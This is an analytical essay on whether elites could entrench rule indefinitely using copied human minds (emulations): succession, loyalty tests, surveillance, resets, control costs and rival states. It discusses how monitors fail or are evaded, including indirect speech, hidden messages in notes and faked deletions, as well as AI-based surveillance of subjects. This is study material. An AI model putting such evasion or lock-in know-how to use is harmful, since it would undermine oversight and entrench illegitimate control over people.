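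Stricter loyalty tests could also harm the regime that uses them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman says the Soviet Union collapsed because Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top while believing that much of the system was terrible, and was unwilling to hold it together by force. A better test might have excluded him. But Shulman also imagines a ruling party that uses AI to raise its members' scores on a loyalty index. The next leaders would come from the highest scorers, who would be people able to sincerely believe the party line even when it changed. He thinks such a system could drive a regime's own successors mad. An elite that used loyalty scores to choose which saved state to copy could make the same mistake within hours.

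### Who chooses the saved state

*AGI and Lock-in* explains why copies of a ruler might not be the safest officials. People want things for themselves in particular, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A copy of an ambitious ruler would probably want to rule, and it would know all the ruler's secrets up to the moment of copying.

If the officials are copies of someone else, the person who controls the saved state can control the government. An ordinary coup requires plotters to win over dozens of officers, but the keeper of the archive could substitute a different saved state overnight, and every soldier started after that would be a copy of the substitute. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because it protects against random damage and would preserve the substitute just as well. The officials who write the briefings have a similar power,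 since a newly started copy knows only what they tell it about current events.

The ruler could require several people to approve any change to the saved state or the briefings. The ruler would then still depend on human supporters, though perhaps five instead of a million. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind inspect later changes and veto them. This could expose a clumsy substitution, but someone still has to start the earlier version and show it the evidence.

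Copying someone with a conscience might not protect the public either. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that machines that refuse to overthrow a democracy are no use if they let someone illegally reprogram them. A ruler might not even need to reprogram an emulation. If a copy refused to fire on a crowd, the ruler could delete it, start another from the same saved state, and tell it the crowd was an invading army.

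## What happens when the rulers die, or stop dying?

A ruler who stays biological will eventually die, even if copied officials obey every order, and someone else will then inherit the saved states. That heir may not share their predecessor's beliefs or may lack the skill to hold the elite together, and rival heirs may fight over the inheritance. An elite with emulations could try to avoid these problems by never replacing its rulers. The benefit would depend on how often succession brings down regimes or changes their goals.

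### Caplan's argument about heirs

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), that succession was the problem Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism failed to solve. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. His colleagues removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes. As they aged, though, they had trouble finding reliable veterans of the Stalin years to lead the party. In 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. His moderate reforms escalated and ended the Soviet Union six years later. China changed faster after Mao died in 1976. Following a brief power struggle, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming and began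 moving towards free markets.

Caplan rejects the alternative explanation that the communist economies worked so badly that any leader would have had to reform them. He argues that both regimes were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In a 2010 blog post on Econlib, he says that Gorbachev's generation "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He thinks the later leaders could have carried on but were unwilling to sacrifice the lives and wealth this would take, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

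The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the leaders, because the Soviet Union of 1985 differed from Stalin's in many other ways. Two regimes are also a small sample. But heirs might plausibly be milder than founders. A contributor to Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that a dictator spends decades eliminating anyone almost as ruthless, so nobody equally brutal is left to take over. The contributor thinks a ruling family like North Korea's may be able to choose brutal successors more reliably, though another participant questions this. An elite with emulations wouldn't need an equally brutal successor, because it could restart an emulation of the founder.

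The Scholar's Stage's *As the Generations Churn* describes a slower process, in which a society's beliefs change mainly as people with new ideas replace people with old ones. This is because most people form their political outlook by about 30 and change it only slightly afterward. Generational replacement would stop among ageless rulers, but it would continue among any soldiers and taxpayers who were still biological.

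### Would ageless rulers last much longer?

Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, he put the chance at 80 percent for Stalin. Sandberg, whom Wiblin was interviewing, disagreed. He had taken databases of political leaders and fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way to estimate how a factor such as age changes the risk of an event. In its simplest form, the model is

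$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta a}$$

Here $h(t)$ is a ruler's risk of losing power after $t$ years in office, $h_0(t)$ is the part of that risk that depends only on time in office, $a$ is the ruler's age, and $\beta$ measures how strongly age raises the risk. For a ruler who doesn't age, $a$ stays fixed while $t$ rises. Sandberg found that authoritarian leaders who didn't age would, on average, stay in power about four years longer than the existing average of roughly 12 years.

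Sandberg's explanation is that few dictators last long enough to die of old age. Their risk of losing power is high at first, falls as they get rid of competitors, and later climbs slowly, partly because of ageing. Most lose power to the people around them. Sandberg gave only this summary in the interview. *AGI and Lock-in*, which cites his estimate, listed the full results as forthcoming in 2023, but no published version seems to have followed. Other researchers therefore can't check his data or assumptions.

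An average over all dictators is also a poor guide to the few who become secure. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) covers 181 leaders of authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, who were in power between 1992 and 2019. Of those who had ruled for at least 20 years, 31 percent died in office, 24 percent fell to revolts and 10 percent fell to coups. Of those who were also at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office.

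These figures allow a rough test of Caplan's claim about Stalin. Dictators who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least 20 years ended up with a median of 30 years in power, so they had about ten years left at the 20-year mark. Suppose half of their exits were deaths from ageing and all their risks were constant. Ending ageing would then double the median time left to about 20 years. The chance of lasting from Stalin's death in 1953 until the interview in 2018 would be

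$$0.5^{65/20} \approx 0.1$$

or 10 percent. Caplan's 80 percent implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 290, while the risk in this calculation is about 1 in 30. Stalin may well have been safer than the typical long-serving dictator, but he would have to have been ten times safer.

Both this calculation and Sandberg's assume that other risks would stay the same if rulers stopped ageing. Those risks might rise, because an ambitious minister of 45 can wait for a ruler of 75 to die, but under an ageless ruler the minister would have to plot or give up. They might also fall, because supporters start looking for a successor when a ruler is visibly ailing, and that would happen less often without ageing. Every ruler in the databases aged, so the data can't show which effect would be larger.

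Ageless rulers might also govern badly. Nyrup finds in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He links older dictators to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. An emulation could keep the mental energy of a 50-year-old, which might prevent some of these problems. But Kendall-Taylor and Frantz blame many mistakes of long-serving rulers on the yes-men around them, and an emulated ruler could have yes-men too.

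### Regimes usually outlive their rulers

A ruler's death endangers a regime less than Caplan's examples might suggest. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 cases of dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived through the following year in 87 percent of them, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit, such as coups and civil wars. Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) puts the figure at about 80 percent for regimes built around one person, and attributes their survival to elites with strong reasons not to change anything.

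The gap between 87 and 43 percent probably exaggerates how safe a natural death is. According to Good Authority, rulers who died in office had held power for 16 years on average, while those who left in other ways had held it for seven. The rulers who died in office had more time to build a stable regime, and many of the others lost power because their regimes were already failing.

These findings are compatible with Caplan's. Stalin's and Mao's deaths count as cases of regime survival because their communist parties stayed in power, but both deaths led to large changes in policy. One year is also too short to detect an heir like Gorbachev, who took over 32 years after Stalin's death. An elite may therefore not need immortal rulers if it mainly wants to keep power, but it has much more to gain from them if it wants its founders' values to last.

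Rulers could make succession smoother by naming an heir early, but most refuse because the heir might gather supporters and take over too soon. Other members of the elite may also object to the choice. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, whom the army removed when he seemed to be arranging for his wife to succeed him.

How an elite shares power affects how well it survives. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, defines a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from. When extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat of Egypt, for example, the regime continued because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. The paper identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime.

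*Why Dictatorships Fall* (2018), by the same three political scientists, reports that military regimes don't last as long as civilian ones. When one person takes control, a military regime tends to last longer, but a party regime tends to fall sooner. A crisis is especially likely when a ruler with that much personal power dies. A technocratic elite might start out more like a ruling party than a junta, with a board of scientists, investors and officials. If the resemblance holds, the board would shorten its rule by letting one member dominate it.

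### How long states last

Historians have better data on the lifespans of states than on those of ruling groups. Samuel Arbesman (2011) analysed 41 ancient empires and found a mean lifespan of 220 years, as Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution* reports. The lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, which implies that an old empire was no more likely to fall in a given year than a young one. With a constant yearly risk of 1 in 220, the chance of lasting four generations is

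$$\left(1-\frac{1}{220}\right)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) repeated the analysis with 168 empires. Their lifespans also fit an exponential distribution, but with a mean of 298 years, which raises the chance to 71 percent.

By contrast, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that their risk of ending rose steeply with age for about two centuries, then levelled off. It suggests environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that extract wealth from the population as possible causes. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the researchers' conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth". If this is right, a state is more likely to survive its first century than the constant-risk formula predicts for the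 same average lifespan.

The disagreement may come partly from what each list includes. Lists of empires leave out states that fell before they became large. The dates are also debatable. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasts about 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately. Ciliberti found no statistically significant departure from an exponential distribution, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the risk was constant.

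Figures of 63 or 71 percent are also too optimistic for a particular group of rulers, because a state can survive many coups. *Here today, gone tomorrow*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. That makes the average reign about 14 years, or about seven emperors a century. Yet some dynasties lasted about 300 years, the upper limit given in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), and would have changed emperors about 20 times in that period.

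Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, told Washington State University that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". An elite that used saved emulations of its founders to prevent change might find such reinvention especially hard.

### How an elite replaces its members

Even an elite with immortal leaders has to fill new posts and replace members who die, defect or fail. It can recruit relatives because it trusts them, but a founder's children may have no talent for running data centres. Examinations select for ability and can keep officials' education similar for centuries. China chose many of its officials this way until 1905, and from the fourteenth century the examinations relied on the same commentaries on the Confucian classics. But Mongol and Manchu conquerors used the examinations too, so the system preserved a way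 of governing without keeping any one group in power.

Existing members can also appoint new ones, as the Soviet leadership did. Caplan thinks the Soviet Union could have avoided its collapse under Gorbachev if the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had considered only hardliners. He doubts that more surveillance of the public would have helped, because the danger came from secret sceptics inside the party. He expects brain scans to be better at finding such sceptics. An elite could also put copies of an emulated candidate through loyalty tests, though these tests have the limits already described.

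The Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517, largely barred sons from inheriting a place in the military elite. They bought boys from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and later from the Caucasus, converted them to Islam, trained them as cavalry and freed them. The sons of these soldiers were born free and usually couldn't rise to the highest ranks, so each generation had to buy its successors. This army defeated the Mongols in 1260 and drove the last crusaders out of Syria in 1291.

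But the sultans' own hold on power was insecure. Roughly fifty of them ruled in 267 years, an average of a little over five years each. A Mamluk was loyal mainly to the man who had bought and trained him and to the comrades he had trained with, so when a new sultan promoted his own men, the previous sultan's men had good reason to resist. Inheritance also gradually returned. Descendants of Sultan Qalawun held the throne for most of the century before 1382, often as figureheads for powerful officers, and many officers left wealth to their children through religious endowments. The regime ended when the Ottomans, who had more and better firearms, conquered it.

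Copying shares some features with the Mamluk system. A lineage of copied officials might have no family in the country and owe its existence to whoever started it. A new ruler would probably want a new lineage, and the old one, which might fill the whole police force, would know it was going to be replaced. Copying preserves skill better, because nobody has to train each recruit from childhood. But an elite that only copied its original members would never gain anyone with a different education or a new idea.

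### Three ways to keep the founders in charge

If one founder uploads and rules without interruption, the regime never has to choose an heir. The ruler remembers every promise and feud since the regime began and keeps learning, so its knowledge stays current. The regime then depends on one mind, which may drift over a century of experience. After an assassination, the elite could restart the ruler from a backup, but it might have to rely on the assassins to learn what had happened since the backup was made.

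An immortal ruler also blocks other people's careers, and an immortal inner circle blocks many more. A ten-seat ruling council whose members each serve 15 years has about 67 vacancies in a century, but none if its members never leave. On this point, Sandberg worries more about universities than dictatorships, because a professor who never aged could keep getting better at academic intrigue. He proposes term limits, perhaps of a century in any one job. A limit that long would not open any founder's post during the first four generations. Rulers may evade shorter limits. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite Kristin McKie's finding that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final constitutional term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get around the limit, and that about half of those succeeded.

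A council of emulated founders would depend less on any one of them, and the findings on party regimes give some reason to prefer it. But founders who take power together may still disagree about how to use it. Stalin's successors forced out Georgy Malenkov after about two years, and Khrushchev after nine.

With emulation, the council would have to give each original person one vote, or members could win by copying themselves. That creates a new kind of dispute, over which copy casts the vote. For example, a founder might serve for thirty years and come to think the public should be allowed to upload. Her colleagues could then start a copy of her from the first year, who still opposes this, and give that copy her seat. Both can honestly say they are the founder. If the law gives the seat to the earliest saved state, whoever controls the archive can remove any member who has changed her mind.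 Giving it to the longest-running copy would instead leave the council stuck with members whose views have drifted or whom someone has corrupted.

A third option is for living people to rule and consult the saved founders on important questions. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could consult reset minds in this way. The living rulers would understand current conditions, and ambitious young people would have posts to compete for. This option seems the best of the three at adapting to change, but it protects the founders' values least, because the living decide when to ask the founders, what to tell them and whether to obey.

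Nursultan Nazarbayev tried something similar in Kazakhstan, without emulation. In 2019, after 29 years in power, he gave up the presidency to a chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept his influence as chairman of the Security Council. During mass protests in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his powerful allies, and the rest of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev. A founder stored as an emulation would be even easier to sideline, because they would have no followers to call on and couldn't tell that nobody was consulting them.

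The living rulers might still want to keep emulations of the founders available, since a founder's approval could help justify unpopular decisions. Opponents who obtained a copy could use it in the same way. In 1605 a man claiming to be Dmitry, the dead son of Ivan the Terrible, took the Russian throne, and at least two more false Dmitrys appeared within a few years. An emulated founder would be harder to dismiss as an impostor because it would have the founder's memories. Two factions could each run a copy, give it their own version of events, and announce that the founder was on their side.

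## Could emulated subjects be controlled, and at what cost?

Rulers who have settled the succession still have to stop everyone else from overthrowing them. If computing becomes cheap, most of the population might be emulations that work for the regime but aren't part of the ruling elite. Whoever controls the computers they run on could listen to them, filter what they learn, slow or delete them, or restore a whole community to an earlier saved state.

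Hanson argues in his blog post *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that governments fall when people who hold enough of the local military power coordinate a rebellion. A totalitarian government therefore tries to stop people from finding out who else would join. If it succeeds, it can survive even when most of its subjects hate it.

### Listening to speech and thought

Everything an emulation says or writes passes through its owner's computer, so the owner can record all of it. The owner may also be able to read what is near the surface of the emulation's mind. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that one emulation could do this to another by matching the activity in parts of its own brain to the activity in the same parts of the other's. The best reader would presumably be a similar emulation, perhaps a copy from the same lineage, but a police force might have trouble relying on such a copy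 because it is also likely to share the suspect's complaints.

Constant listening would stop most ordinary conspiracies, since a plotter has to approach other people and one recorded sentence may be enough for an arrest. After a riot, investigators could also start a suspect's saved state from the night before and ask it what it was planning.

But Hanson doubts that reading surface thoughts would reveal much more than monitoring everything people say and write. Rebels could talk indirectly, and a shallow reading of their minds might miss the same hints that a listener would. Copies of one person might not need to talk at all to coordinate.

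Hanson also expects lazy, corrupt or rebellious enforcers to help the rebels. A lazy watcher skips part of the log, a corrupt one takes bribes to write clean reports, and a rebellious one records a real plot as a joke. The usual remedy is to watch officials more closely than the public, which takes more watchers. If the regime needs one watcher for every ten people, including the watchers themselves, a tenth of the population will do no other work.

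### Limiting news and contact

An emulation senses only what its computer feeds it, so a regime could censor the news it receives more thoroughly than any government has managed with biological people. Workers might never learn that people abroad live better, or that a revolt has begun in the next data centre. Hanson thinks contact with outsiders endangers totalitarian governments because it lets their subjects learn such things, escape, or coordinate through people abroad.

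False news has to be consistent, though, or people who meet will notice the differences. The copies in "The Cookie Monster" discover what has happened to them partly by comparing dates. Many jobs also require true information. An engineer can't improve an export product without knowing what foreign customers complain about. And if a sympathetic censor lets a true story through even once, the regime can't make people forget it without resetting them.

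An emulation could escape by sending a copy of itself abroad while the original stayed at work, so the regime would not lose workers as East Germany did. About 2.7 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, left East Germany from 1949 to 1961, and the government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. An escaped emulation would still give a rival a trained worker who knew some of the regime's secrets, and the copy could try to send news home.

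### Slowing and deleting minds

Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. At a thousandth of human speed, a dissident would cost about a thousandth as much to run and take nearly three years to experience one day, which would be too slow to take part in any revolt. Deletion would remove the dissident permanently, provided no other copy exists.

These powers are most useful against individuals and small groups. Hanson thinks kill switches would offer little advantage because governments already find it easy to kill people who aren't organised. Using these powers against a large group would hurt the rulers too. For example, pausing every engineer who had joined a strike would end the strike but still leave the power stations without engineers.

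Guards could also fake a deletion. Killing a biological prisoner leaves a body to inspect, but a guard who reports deleting an emulation may have kept a saved copy to sell or restart later. To check that no copy survived, the rulers would have to search every drive the guard could have used, or require several guards to witness each deletion and hope that they weren't all colluding.

### Resetting a whole community

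Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a much stronger form of control in two blog posts of July 2021. He imagined a community of emulations living in a virtual environment. If its government turned authoritarian, it could reprogram the environment so that certain things could never change, such as who rules or which religion is dominant. If one of these were about to change, the software could block the action responsible or return the whole community to an earlier state.

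Emulated people on a server would not have to age or die, and nothing in their world would wear out as long as the server kept running. People outside could still alter or destroy the server, but it might be light years from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky thought such a society could stay the same for billions of years.

A reset could undo even a successful revolution by returning the rebels to a state from before they had thought of it. The software would only have to recognise that something forbidden was happening, without interpreting hints or the subjects' thoughts.

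However, a coup may be hard to recognise. Software that resets the community when someone removes the ruler won't react if officers keep the ruler as a figurehead, as Mamluk officers did with Qalawun's descendants. If the programmers write a broader rule to cover such cases, ordinary changes of minister might also trigger a reset.

A reset also restores the conditions that led to the revolt. If people rebelled after twenty years because they were overworked, they may well rebel after another twenty. To avoid repeating roughly the same two decades, the regime would have to work out why people revolted and change the starting point accordingly.

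Someone has to maintain the server and the software. The reset can't restrain a technician who works outside the environment, and one who sympathised with the rebels could disable it or use it on the rulers.

### Hanson's objection

Hanson wrote *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* in response to Karnofsky's posts. He objects that Karnofsky treats the virtual world as a kind of afterlife, where nothing people do affects the real one. Hanson expects emulations to do most of the economy's work, including building, powering and cooling the computers and writing the software. Most of them would have to work most of the time just to pay for their own computing. A ruler who kept a large population in a fantasy would pay for all those computers and get nothing useful back. Billionaires could already pay people to live on an island and act out a story, but Hanson knows of none who wants this enough to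 do it even on a small scale.

If the subjects do useful work instead, resetting them erases the skills they have since learned. Hanson expects an emulation economy to grow fast, with constant changes in equipment, organisations and relations with outsiders. Workers restored from copies made generations ago would be trained for jobs that no longer existed. He thinks working practices and business relationships would keep changing even after technology stopped advancing. He also expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so workers would have to retire within a few subjective centuries and be replaced by younger ones. A regime that never added new people would therefore become less productive even without resets.

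Hanson thinks control is possible but takes too many resources where there are rivals. Spies and restrictions on useful news use up resources that a freer society could spend on growth. He makes exceptions for a world government, which would have no outside competition, and for places so easy to defend that their rulers needn't worry about outsiders. He says he worries about those.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that the full reset was an extreme case, meant partly to aid intuition. A regime could be more competitive if it reset everyone's mind but kept particular information, such as research results. He also pointed out that modern governments have differed widely in ideology and respect for human rights, yet could still compete with one another. If a regime only wants to lock in who rules and what people may worship, it may not have to give up much growth.

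The savings from a partial reset depend on what workers need to know. Suppose the regime resets its engineers every year, and they then spend a month, a twelfth of their working time, reading notes on what their predecessors discovered. The regime could reduce that time with Shulman's method of training and testing one copy before copying it into all the posts. Each post would still lose its local knowledge, such as which pump sticks in cold weather or which supplier lies about delivery dates. Rebels could also hide messages in the notes, as they do in "The Cookie Monster".

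### What slower growth would do

Suppose a free society doubles in size every $d$ months, and control reduces a regime's growth rate by a fraction $c$. If the two start equal, then after $t$ months the free society is larger by a factor of

$$R = 2^{ct/d}$$

With monthly doubling, a regime that grows at 90 percent of the free society's rate has $c = 0.1$. Its rival is about 2.3 times as large after one year and 64 times as large after five. Smaller losses matter much less:

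| Growth rate lost to control | Rival's relative size after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 1% | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 64 |
| 25% | 8 | about 33,000 |

The example implausibly assumes that both societies could keep doubling for five years. Sixty doublings would make the free society about a billion billion times its original size, and it would run out of materials or energy long before that. If growth stopped after 20 doublings, a millionfold increase, the free society would never be more than four times as large as a regime that lost 10 percent, and the regime could then catch up.

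The gap between the two societies depends more on how many times their economies double than on how many years pass. If both could grow only as fast as today's supply of AI processors, which doubles about every nine months, the same 10 percent loss would make the rival only 1.6 times as large after five years. In an economy growing at 3 percent a year, the rival would need a century to become a third larger. A repressive state in today's economy might therefore last for generations with a loss that would ruin it in an emulation economy.

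The example also assumes that control reduces growth every month. This could happen if guards used computers that would otherwise help build more computers. But if guarding took a tenth of what the regime produced and the rulers made up the loss by consuming less, growth might not slow. The rulers might also copy the rival's inventions instead of paying to develop their own.

A free rival society would also have expenses, such as the high lobbying costs that Hanson expects from coalitions of lineages. A fair comparison would subtract these from the rival's growth. Even if the rival grew larger, it would still have to be willing to fight.

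### How expensive is control?

Historical evidence suggests controlling people can be expensive, but it doesn't give a value for $c$. In the 1980s, about 1 percent of East Germans were unofficial informers for the Stasi, the secret police. The share varied by region, partly because each Stasi district office decided how to run its own surveillance, although most other policy came from Berlin. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) uses this variation by comparing places on either side of the old district borders.

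Researchers found that more spying in East Germany led to lower trust in strangers and worse economic results after Germany reunified in 1990. An increase in spying of one standard deviation, which was more than a third of the average level, reduced a person's monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Less education seems to be a main reason. These losses continued after the regime had gone, so they don't show how much the spying slowed East Germany while it existed. The government still fell in 1989 despite its many informers.

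Limiting information can do more immediate harm. After Google withdrew its services from mainland China, economists there published about 28 percent less than expected based on the output of economists in neighbouring regions, according to Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information accessibility and knowledge creation*. The effect was stronger for top scholars. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* reports that Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge also innovated less and produced lower-quality work. The losses were greater where local filters blocked websites or firms had few other sources of foreign information.

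An emulation regime could impose much heavier restrictions than the loss of one company's services. But a 28 percent fall in economists' papers doesn't mean a 28 percent fall in economic growth. A regime could also give its researchers much better access to information than everyone else, though it would then have to worry most about the loyalty of its best-informed people.

Surveillance may not hold back technology. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied purchases of facial-recognition AI by Chinese authorities. Local unrest led governments to buy more of it, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts also became more innovative. This is evidence against the idea that repression always slows innovation, but the firms were working on surveillance, so the result may not apply to medicine or farm machinery.

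*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that AI also makes surveillance cheaper by greatly reducing the labour needed to watch a large population. The savings would be especially large if emulations are expensive to run. By the 2026 cost estimates, an AI listener for every emulation would add less than 0.1 percent to the cost of running it, while an emulated watcher for every ten emulations would cost more than a hundred times as much.

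Hanson suspected in 2021 that rebels could evade any AI below human level by talking indirectly. Language models have since become much better at understanding hints. If they can catch most plots, monitoring conversations would barely slow the regime's growth, and the first row of the table would be closer to the truth than the third. Restricting what people learn would still slow growth, because engineers who know less are less useful, however well the regime monitors them.

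The easiest subjects to control would be people who don't want to rebel. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that a dictatorship with advanced technology could design a population to endorse its leader, and would then not need to watch it. The essay also describes a scenario in which Stalin uploads himself in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. It suggests that such a regime could last indefinitely if outsiders left it alone.

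Designing contented people requires the ability to edit minds, which an elite might lack. It could instead fill its cities with copies of people who already liked the regime when it scanned them. The copies might become discontented after years of hard work for low pay, and the regime would still have to watch for that. But if they stayed content, the regime would spend little on control, and Hanson's argument would be much weaker.

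### Karnofsky's second thoughts

A few months after the exchange with Hanson, Karnofsky wrote in *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in was one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He called his earlier discussion of it "hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. He still found lock-in plausible, and explained why by asking what had stopped past rulers from keeping their societies the same forever.

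Past societies changed partly because rulers died and new generations replaced the people they ruled. Governments also had limited ability to monitor and control events. Droughts and shortages disrupted their plans, and many governments wanted to improve things, not preserve them. Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly weaken all of these sources of change. For instance, digital people need not die or be replaced, and a ruler could use many copies to monitor everyone else.

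Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from abroad, as Hanson had emphasised. So Karnofsky thinks lock-in is more likely if outside competition is weak, whether because one power wins, the main powers agree to leave one another alone, or distant settlements are easy to defend.

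He describes three kinds of long-run future. Governments might lock in whatever they choose. Competition might continue, with the predictable result that the hardest-working and most aggressive minds take over. Or people might protect real freedom and variety, perhaps by preventing the other two futures. Hanson's emulation economy resembles the second, so his objection to lock-in doesn't imply that most emulations would be free to live as they liked.

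Karnofsky adds that a society that rejects lock-in can always change its mind later, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in might be enough to make it permanent. If a free society had a 1 percent chance per generation of adopting lock-in, the cumulative chance would be only 3 or 4 percent over three or four generations, but would reach 50 percent after about 69. This reasoning only works if lock-in can't be reversed, which is the claim in dispute.

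### Could emulations strike?

Emulations that strike can win concessions worth at most what the rulers would lose by doing without them. For one copy in an ordinary job, that might be a few hours' work, because the rulers could delete the copy and start another from yesterday's saved state. A commenter on *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* compares emulations to dairy cows and says farmers would treat cows even worse if they could photocopy them.

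Another commenter replied that emulations could move to a different server if the owner demanded too much, as tenants can leave a bad landlord. The first commenter doubted this would help, because the next owner could also choose to run another copy of a brilliant and obedient worker instead. Under a monopoly, there would be no other owner to move to.

According to Hanson, competition might leave little profit in slavery. If wages are already close to the cost of the computer, an owner who pays nothing saves very little. A regime might still have political reasons to forbid its workers to leave, and low profits from slavery wouldn't give the workers any say in how it governed them.

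A lineage could have much more bargaining power than any of its members. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive lineages, and expects each lineage to negotiate over work as a unit. If copies of one engineer run every power station, they could all stop at once, and the rulers would have no electricity until others learned the job. The engineers could demand a great deal if that training took three months at human speed, but replacements who could train five times faster would need less than three weeks.

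The rulers could reset the strikers to a date before the dispute. This might work if the strike began with something accidental, such as a rumour or an insult from a minister. It would work less well if the job itself was intolerable, because the same person would probably decide to strike again. As a safeguard, the rulers could train a second lineage for every essential job. They would then have to accept some less productive workers and prevent the two lineages from agreeing to strike together.

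A regime that uses the single best lineage for every job gets the most work done, but it also gives that lineage the most power over the regime. With ten equally important lineages in each job, a strike by one would stop a tenth of the work, and the other nine could probably cover for it. Variety would therefore protect the rulers from strikes as it does from mass defection among soldiers, with a similar loss of efficiency.

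### What leverage would biological people keep?

Biological people couldn't compete with cheap emulations for jobs, so they could no longer threaten to strike in most of the economy. Hanson expects them to live on their investments, somewhat as retirees do now, and notes that people today rarely kill retirees or steal from them.

However, retirees today can vote, and many have children with jobs. The courts that protect their savings also protect workers' savings. Under a technocratic elite, biological people might own shares in data centres whose managers took no orders from them. Their income would then depend on whether the elite itself needed the property laws, for example to settle disputes among its members. People who owned nothing when emulations arrived would have no wages or investments.

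A commenter on the essay *the technology of liberalism* argues that ordinary people had political power because many of them could do serious violence, not because they were productive, since "a slave in a diamond mine can be very productive". In this view, democracy became possible when it was easy to teach a peasant to shoot a knight. If so, losing their jobs might matter less to biological people than losing the ability to threaten the rulers.

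Ordinary people would keep some ability to disrupt emulations for as long as emulations depended on physical things that people could reach. They could refuse to repair the data centres, or sabotage the power lines and cooling water. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few dense cities, which would concentrate the targets. Rulers who expected trouble would have a reason to build robot guards and repairers before taking away anyone's income.

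*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, for two reasons. The first is that laws work by threatening punishment, which doesn't deter AI agents. This applies less to emulations, which could fear punishment as much as their originals did. The second is that AI will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. Emulation could do the same to nearly everyone who stayed biological.

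An elite couldn't pause or reset biological people, so it would have to rely on ordinary police methods, such as the facial recognition that reduced unrest in China. It might also pay them. If the emulation economy were doubling every month, a generous pension for every biological person would soon cost a tiny fraction of its output, probably less than guarding them. But recipients would have a reason to stay quiet, because the rulers could stop the pension at any time and nobody receiving it would have the power to prevent that.

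## Does lasting control require a single world authority?

Hanson's argument that control slows growth too much applies only to a regime with rivals. If he is right, an elite with a monopoly on emulation has to protect itself from foreign rivals as well as from its own subjects.

### How outsiders can end a regime

The most obvious danger from other states is invasion. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lost a world war after 12 years, and the Aztec empire, which lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies defeated it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists slower ways for other states to undo a bad government. People can emigrate from the badly governed country, foreign technology can reach those who stay, and a flourishing neighbour can give reformers something to copy. A country with a ruinous economic system may also fall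 behind.

A monopoly on emulation would be especially vulnerable to foreign rivals, because an escaped copy could take its secrets abroad, and a foreign laboratory could end the monopoly without military force by developing emulation itself.

Some regimes have lasted for generations without ruling the world. The Tokugawa shoguns did so partly by keeping foreigners out. Three generations of one family have ruled North Korea since 1948, even though it borders South Korea, whose economy is about twenty times larger. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi attributes the North's outsized influence to its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul. These weapons probably also help the regime survive.

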